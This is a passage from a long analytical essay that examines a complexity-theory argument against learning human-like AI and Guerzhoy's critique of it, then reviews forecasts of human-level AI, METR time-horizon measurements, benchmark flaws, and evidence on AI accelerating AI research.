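Landgrebe and Smith are confident that no learning system will acquire a reliable model of human behaviour, but they have no theorem about learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove one. It accepts for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. According to its proof, nobody could find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data. The paper concludes that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

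### Hard problems and reductions

A finished sudoku is easy to check, but finding the solution may take a lot of trial and error. Quanta Magazine (2023) uses this example to explain two classes of problem. *NP* contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and *P* contains those that a computer can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

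Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by connecting it to one they already know is hard. For example, no known method can quickly decide, for every map, whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. Now suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Any map can be turned into a timetabling problem of this kind by inventing one exam for each country and, for each border, one pupil who takes the exams of the two countries on either side. The exams fit into three slots exactly when three colours are enough for the map. So a fast method for all such timetabling problems could also be used to decide quickly whether three colours are enough for any map.

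This kind of translation is called a *reduction*. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Colouring maps with three colours is NP-hard, so the reduction shows that the timetable problem is too.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation $s$ is a string of up to $n$ bits, and each behaviour is a shorter string. Her computer has room for a program of at most $K$ bits. She has to find a program $A$ within that limit such that

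$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might display in situation $s$. The fraction is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ only has to be *non-negligible*, meaning it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose a customer in a café says that he has spilled his coffee. If there are 512 possible responses, and a person might give any of four of them, then choosing at random succeeds about 0.8% of the time. A program that succeeded 0.9% of the time in situations like this would beat chance by 0.1 percentage points, which could be enough to meet the requirement. Dr Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task this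 easy, because if it is intractable, then building a convincing imitation of a person must be at least as hard. They call the task *AI-by-Learning*.

### The proof

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit, along with a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or every program of that size satisfies

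$$\Pr\big[M(x)=y\big] \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is one half, the last term is about $10^{-30}$, so these programs do no better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which of the two is true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the corresponding behaviour, and setting $K$ equal to $k$. She would run the method repeatedly, test the programs it returned on new pairs, and see how well the best one scored. If a perfect program exists, the method will at least sometimes return one that beats chance by a noticeable margin. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance by that much, and whatever the method returns will be right about half the time. A program that was right 55% of the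 time would stand out after 10,000 test pairs, because luck typically shifts the score by only about half a percentage point. Smaller margins need more tests, but still a manageable number.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. But Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Hirahara's reductions use random choices, so ruling out a fast method requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP: that even fast methods that use randomness and rarely make mistakes cannot solve every problem in NP. Most experts believe this too, but nobody has proved it.

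According to the theorem, if that assumption holds, no fast method works for *every* source of examples and *every* size limit for which a suitable program exists. Any particular source might still be easy to learn from.

### The size limit

Hirahara's hard cases are hard because of the limit on the program's size. In these cases, a very simple kind of rule fits the examples. It counts the 1s in certain positions of $x$ and answers according to whether the total is odd or even. Each example gives an equation about which positions count, and a computer can solve these equations quickly by Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the way pupils solve simultaneous equations at school. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits is easy, but deciding whether a much shorter program could express it is hard.

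So Dr Ingenia could learn from these examples if she had room for a program of about $n$ bits, because she needs about one bit per position to record whether it counts. That exceeds the limit in the hard cases by a factor that grows with $n$, so slightly more memory would not be enough. But $n$ bits is only the length of a single situation. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that she can buy more memory, but they don't discuss how much easier this would make the cases their proof relies on.

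They could probably avoid this difficulty. Hirahara notes that, under the kind of assumptions cryptographers make, learning is hard even without such a limit. A good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key, and using a bigger program doesn't help. But the hard examples would then come from something like a cipher, and people in cafés don't behave like one.

### Guerzhoy's objection

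Michael Guerzhoy, who also replied to the octopus argument, accepts that the proof shows that *some* sources of examples are too hard to learn from, but argues that it doesn't show human behaviour is one of them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) summarises this critique, which he published in the same journal as the theorem.

His critique applies the same proof to other tasks. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. If the photographs are the situations and the labels are the behaviours, the proof would show that learning to label photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well for years. It would also show that learning to sort pictures by brightness is intractable, although a program only has to average the brightness of each picture's pixels.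 The proof gives these absurd results because it uses no facts about people, photographs or brightness.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". A reduction can start from any hard problem, so that alone is not a flaw. But the translated examples count as human behaviour only because the paper's definition allows any source of examples to count. The timetable reduction has the same gap. It produces schools in which every pupil takes exactly two exams, so it doesn't show that a real school will have trouble with its timetable.

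Guerzhoy also gives an example of a problem that is hard in general but easy in a special case. Suppose a host has a list of conditions for a party, such as "Anna comes or Ben stays at home". Deciding whether any guest list meets all the conditions is the *satisfiability* problem, which is NP-hard in general. But the problem is easy if each condition has only two alternatives. When one alternative fails, the other must hold, so the host can follow the consequences and see whether they lead to a contradiction. With three alternatives, ruling out one still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply.

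Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, if the café customer spills tea instead of coffee, the waiter will do much the same thing. In Hirahara's hard cases, by contrast, changing any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer. Nobody has proved that human behaviour has enough structure to make learning it tractable, but van Rooij and colleagues need to prove that it doesn't.

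### Inductive bias

A learner also needs to suit the structure of its data. Suppose each situation is three bits long and the answer is yes or no. There are 8 possible situations and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. After the learner has seen the answers for 5 situations, 8 rules still fit. For each unseen situation, 4 of those rules give yes and 4 give no. The examples alone give no reason to prefer either answer, so the learner has to favour some rules over others.

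This preference is called *inductive bias*. Image networks often use the same weights on every part of a picture, which favours rules that recognise a cat wherever it appears. Guerzhoy also cites research showing that neural networks trained in the usual way learn simple functions before more complicated ones. Such a bias improves learning if simple rules describe the data well and harms it otherwise.

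According to Guerzhoy, anyone who wanted to repair the proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and show that a particular learning system, with its own inductive bias, fails to learn human behaviour. A proof that covers every possible source of examples avoids both tasks, but only because it leaves out what makes human behaviour different from other sources.

Another possible repair is to look for a small part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, a bank clerk could answer yes or no according to a secret code that no machine could learn by watching her. But another clerk couldn't learn it that way either, so a machine that failed would still perform at a human level. The critic would have to find a part of human behaviour that people do learn but that is intractable for machines to learn. Guerzhoy sees defining such a part as a barrier too.

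### How much the theorem says about existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues expected people to point to the success of current AI. They answer that systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests, and that rigorous tests reveal large differences from people. They write that the systems, no matter how much they improve, will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Such a system could still be right almost all the time. There are $2^{100}$ possible situations of 100 bits, and a system that was wrong in $2^{90}$ of them would be right about 99.9% of the time if all were equally likely.

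They also make the stronger claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. Twenty tokens picked at random would almost never make a sensible reply, whereas LLMs usually reply as a person might. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer and longer, and that tests use only short ones. But human situations have a limited length too, and the theorem doesn't specify the length at which learning becomes impractical.

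*10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. This goes too far, since the theorem also covers methods that use randomness and succeed only occasionally. But hardness results often don't prevent success in practice. Airlines schedule their crews every month, although the general scheduling problem is NP-hard. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences that P = NP would have, while secret codes remain unbreakable. This is roughly what we would expect if most problems people care about have structure that a learner can use, since ciphers are designed to lack such structure.

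The theorem is also about how closely a program imitates people, whereas AGI is about ability. A program that gave the correct answer where everybody makes the same mistake would not be human-like, but it would be at least as able as a person. And a program that learns by running code or checking proofs gets information that isn't in any record of what people do. The theorem applies to any way of processing examples of human behaviour, but not to learning from other sources.

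Van Rooij and colleagues argue mainly against people who call AGI inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed needs a fast procedure that provably finds the thing if it exists. This is a fair reply to someone who claims certainty, but most forecasters claim only that AGI is likely. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers couldn't avoid the theorem by modelling one human capacity at a time, because if they could quickly build the parts and join them together, they would have a fast method for the whole. This second argument depends on the claim that the whole is intractable.

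Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy objects that the theorem also makes no assumptions about the data. Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in 2026 without adding any such assumptions, and said that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning. The theorem can't support that comparison, because it doesn't estimate how many years anything would take. They also said that existing computational models of human thinking are either tractable but limited to a narrow range of situations, or general but intractable. This is a gap in cognitive science, but engineers may not need to close it before building AGI, since they trained LLMs to write grammatical English without a complete theory of grammar.

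### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people within a few years, without astronomical amounts of data. If the human brain is a kind of computer, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one computational process learns human behaviour in a reasonable time.

An obvious reply is that evolution has given children brains that are good at learning language and at working out what other people want, so they start with a very good inductive bias. They also ask questions and get corrected, whereas Dr Ingenia only collects examples. A child's success therefore shows that a system with the right bias can learn human behaviour, but not that an arbitrary machine could learn the same things from the same experience. The theorem doesn't show that a machine couldn't have the right bias.

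The difficulty then becomes finding the bias. Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues argued in 2020 that using evolution to explain tractable thinking only relocates the problem, because evolution's search may itself be intractable. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, far less than the weights of a large language model. But Hirahara's theorem shows that a short program can be very hard to find, so the genome's small size does not settle whether evolution's search was tractable.

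Guerzhoy replies that evolution did produce creatures with human language. If it did so through a physical process that P ≠ NP makes intractable, then something exponentially unlikely must have happened on Earth. A selection effect could explain why we see such an event, since only planets where it happened have observers. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such a coincidence. It seems easier still to doubt that the problem evolution solved was intractable, since nobody has shown that it was.

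Evolution's success doesn't show that engineers have the resources to repeat its search. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and even a polynomial-time search can require far more computation than any company has. But engineers don't have to repeat the whole search. They can study brains, keep the network designs that work, and train on text written by people, whose brains evolution has already shaped.

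## Forecasts of human-level AI and the measured progress behind them

Nobody has proved that engineers will build a human-level AI, or that they can't, so both sides also argue from forecasts. Some forecasters expect such a system around 2030, and others around the middle of the century. They disagree about whether recent fast progress will continue and how much the tests that record it really measure.

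### Forecasts in years

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts two milestones. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is more than human-level AI requires.

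In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A forecaster's median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. They moved their dates mainly because programming agents had improved faster than they expected. They think automated programming would speed up AI research and so bring the more general milestone closer.

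In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is $u_0$ today and the doubling time is $d$, it reaches a level $u$ after

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates give a wait of $5\log_2 19$, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

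Today's uplift is hard to measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but thinks its figures are too low. Starting the forecast from 1.2 would move the date to the spring of 2029. The growth rate matters more, since a doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. Some of the evidence for the growth rate comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff guessed how much AI speeds them up. Their answers went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is the median for a selected group of heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean. The forecasters think the staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but that this would explain the fast growth only if the overestimate had also grown a lot. Kokotajlo still uses a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt have the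 impression that uplift has been growing more slowly.

Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a new law or a voluntary pause would delay the real dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed for much later dates in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025): Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist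 in 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after 2085.

OpenAI has published targets for AI that can do research. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that he expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "automated AI researcher" it wants by March 2028 would still work under human supervision, and AI research is only one occupation, so meeting this target would not by itself amount to human-level AI.

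Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, extrapolates a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The essay also considers that the trend might stop because larger models bring diminishing gains, because more data and computation don't produce a great researcher's judgement, or because the industry runs short of chips and electricity. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off yet. Both companies have evidence that outsiders lack, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect fast progress.

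### Forecasts in decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that performs at least as well as a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *Superforecasters*, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

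Many readers will remember only the year 2050, but the panel did not give AGI an even chance of arriving by then. For a single forecaster,

$$P(\text{AGI by 2050}) = P(\text{AGI by 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{AGI by 2100})$$

With the panel's medians, this comes to $0.8 \times 0.5$, or about 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose the panel had only three experts:

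| Expert | AGI by 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives by 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 28.5%. Other combinations of individual answers would make it higher than 40%, so it can only be calculated from those answers.

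The question also asked whether more than half the panelists would agree that AGI existed. That is slightly different from asking whether it would exist, since experts may disagree about whether a given system is AGI. An update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected an error involving this kind of wording in an earlier question. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it fast, so her answer of 25% would not reflect her own uncertainty.

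A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's first forecasts on many questions about AI and found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

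An older survey shows how much the wording of the question matters. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The respondents either understood the questions differently or had not thought them through, and in both cases the dates deserve less trust.

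People on the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI earlier than the experts do. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that in February 2026 their median forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, and July 2033 for general AI. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. There was no clear trend, since the forecast for the easier milestone had moved six months later and the one for general AI nine months earlier.

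Andrej Karpathy bases his estimate of about a decade on his experience building AI systems. Asked what was holding agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped with the forecasts for *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo's group published in 2025. It had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the group's other forecasters expected.

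### Doubts about the route

Yann LeCun doubts that more progress of the same kind will lead to human-level AI. In October 2024, he called transformers and current approaches incompatible with human-level intelligence, according to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*. In a 2025 panel survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Gary Marcus, who offered Elon Musk the bet about everyday tasks, still disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

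Even if these doubts are correct, human-level AI could arrive soon, because somebody could find a better design. The doubts are also hard to test unless the doubter specifies what counts as a new approach. Developers have already added trial-and-error training, software tools and external memory to language models. If a system with several more additions reached human level, LeCun could say it was no longer the kind of system he had meant.

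### What the forecasts assume about learning on the job

Kokotajlo thinks that researchers have overcome most of the supposed limits of current AI, but he takes two seriously, continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example). He wrote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, but that he didn't know. He also doubted that AI needs it to automate AI research. A company could instead pool the experience of all its deployed agents, give them huge collections of files, and update their weights regularly. Automated researchers could then help remove the remaining limits.

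This is plausible for AI research, where much of the work leaves digital records and a program can often be tested within minutes. It is less convincing for jobs such as therapy and negotiation, where records are scarce and results take longer to appear. Kokotajlo's forecast for those jobs depends on the automated researchers finding a better way for machines to learn.

| Who | Forecast or target | Assumption about learning from experience |
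|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder by mid-2028 | Workarounds may be enough to automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not stated, but people would supervise the work |
| Anthropic | Tasks that take people weeks, in 2027 | Not stated; the trend in task length has to continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute | About 40% for AGI by 2050 | None built in; the definition covers results in desk jobs, however the AI learns |
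| Karpathy | About a decade | Researchers still have to solve it, along with other problems |
| LeCun | No date for current approaches | AI needs a different design |

### How METR measures task length

The trend that Anthropic extends is based on METR's *time horizon*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then has an AI system attempt them and fits a curve to the system's chance of success, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%. Task length is measured in the person's working time, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon may take much more or less than 12 hours to finish a 12-hour task.

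If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve for a task of length $t$ has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $k$ determines how fast success falls off. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, $k$ would be about 0.84. The model would then complete a 40-hour task about 32% of the time. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes, although a curve fitted to this kind of data is not a good guide to such high reliability.

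The 50% success rate matters when comparing AI with people, because an employer can accept it only when somebody can easily spot the failures. A programmer can run a test and ask the AI to try again, but a hospital can't just try again after giving a patient the wrong dose.

The growth has been very fast. Anthropic gives about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 another year after that. It says the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to

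$$12 \times 2^{12/4} = 96 \text{ hours}$$

or more than two working weeks. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would grow to about 39 hours, roughly one week.

The experts on the panel apparently did not expect this pace to continue. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, which would take about five and a half months at the recent pace and under ten months at the older one. The panelists also predicted a horizon of about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, and METR announced the Mythos result before the survey closed. This suggests that they underestimated progress on METR's tasks, though they could still be right about how long AI will take to match the rest of human ability.

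### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR says it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Too few of them are that long, so the top of the curve depends on a handful of results. New ones are expensive because METR has to design tasks that take a skilled person several weeks, then find people willing to do them. In late 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027.

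He also pointed out problems with the method. The people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones, so an hour is not quite the same measure at both ends of the scale. METR also fits a single curve to all the results, so a model can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. For example, improvement on very short tasks can make the curve steeper and move its 50% success point toward shorter tasks. Kokotajlo doubts that these flaws make a large difference.

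The length also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on large programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. An AI with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 240 hours of work on the first kind and four to six hours on the second. A system can make progress on its own for longer when it can repeatedly test whether its last step worked, but most jobs don't offer such tests.

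Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to a human-level worker. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is less than three and a half years of progress at the recent pace and about six at the older one. In April 2026 he lowered his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

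A time horizon doesn't measure learning on the job. Each task starts from scratch with written instructions, whereas an employee builds on what she learned in earlier work. An AI could have a time horizon of several weeks and still not remember in June what a customer told it in May.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that impressive scores do not show general ability, and they give SWE-bench as their main example. In this benchmark, an AI tries to fix real problems in public software projects, and each project's own tests are run on the fix. The best systems scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. OpenAI stopped reporting this score in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that AI often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that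 leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the problems and solutions are public and had got into the training data (*contamination*).

Bad tests make a system look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. The audit found about 82 flawed problems. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84%. A reader can't tell how much each fault contributed to a score of 80%. Anthropic nevertheless wrote four months later that AI had "saturated" SWE-bench within two years and used this as evidence of progress.

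SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, includes software that was not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that longer and harder tasks account for some of the drop.

In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess what it had been. Knowing the subject hardly helps anyone guess which wrong answer an examiner wrote, so the result suggests that the models had seen the question in training. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. AI systems that grade other systems' answers also tend to give higher scores to longer answers with citations and neat formatting, even when those answers are no more accurate.

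On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result, which inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith explain these faults with *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school inspector might count how many pupils can read a page aloud. If teachers find out and have pupils rehearse that page, the count no longer shows how well they read. AI developers have strong reasons to prepare for specific tests in the same way, because investors and customers compare scores.

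They say that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible. They also attribute high error rates and outages to AI-written code, but add in a footnote that AI is very effective in software engineering when people review its work carefully.

### Problems with no published answer

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Testing this requires problems whose answers nobody could have leaked. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, found that AI systems failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became complex enough, and Landgrebe and Smith say this already supports their prediction. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs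 it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. But the puzzle is famous, and introductory programming courses may include the solution, so novelty is not the obvious reason for the failure. Accumulated errors could also explain it, since a system that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time.

New mathematics is a better test, because an answer that nobody has found can't be in the training data. In July 2026, for example, a user working with an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

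In September, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations based on work by the same unreleased model. These equations describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, the median expert in a survey by Murphy and colleagues had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. If OpenAI's claim is correct, AI did so 14 years before that date.

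These results count against the prediction that machines must fail on anything truly new. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a new theorem still follows from familiar axioms, whereas the rules of human life change. They could also point out that the model's success rate is unknown, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems it attempted. A fairer test would fix a list of unsolved problems in advance and count the failures too.

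FrontierMath, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes its list of problems in advance and keeps nearly all the problems and answers private. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the hardest tier, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. But private problems can still be flawed, and in June 2026 Epoch had to publish a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Mathematics is also an unusually tidy subject. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) includes AI's continuing struggles to run a business in its review of the year's evidence. Running a business takes many different skills over many months, and nobody can check the decisions with a proof.

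### AI that does AI research

The forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon depend on AI speeding up its own development, so evidence from inside AI companies matters a great deal. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more lines of code are not the same as more useful work. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

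METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains why it has become difficult to run randomised trials, which are normally better evidence than polls. In these trials, researchers randomly assign tasks for developers to do with or without AI, then compare the times. Developers withhold tasks that they expect AI to speed up, since they might have to do them without it. This leaves the tasks where AI helps least, so the measured gain is too small. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

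Anthropic also tests Claude on research tasks. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The improvement between the two models is very large, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic check.

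In another test, agents running on Claude had more freedom to investigate whether a weaker AI can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

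Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged which choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. As Anthropic admits, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the test uses only moments when they chose badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments.

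In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers and had the papers' own authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models have come out since. But the task is closer to ordinary research than making a program faster, because the quality of the answer depended on expert judgement rather than a score the agents could keep improving.

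OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek says this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, a researcher who has three agents try the same idea in different ways may use only one of the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

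If AI were already speeding up AI research several times over, new models should probably be improving faster than before. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, can help check this. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the AI Futures Project used a current rate of 15. So the index has risen at a fairly steady rate while code per engineer at Anthropic went up eightfold. The extra code may contribute little to better models, perhaps because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Or each improvement may be getting harder to find, and progress would have slowed without AI's help.

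## Whether dangerous AI has to be human-level

Someone who is sure that human-level AI will never arrive can ignore forecasts of when it will, but it doesn't follow that AI will never do anything terrible. Landgrebe and Smith come close to drawing that conclusion. Fjelland and Denning also think AGI is out of reach, but they expect machines to do serious harm anyway.

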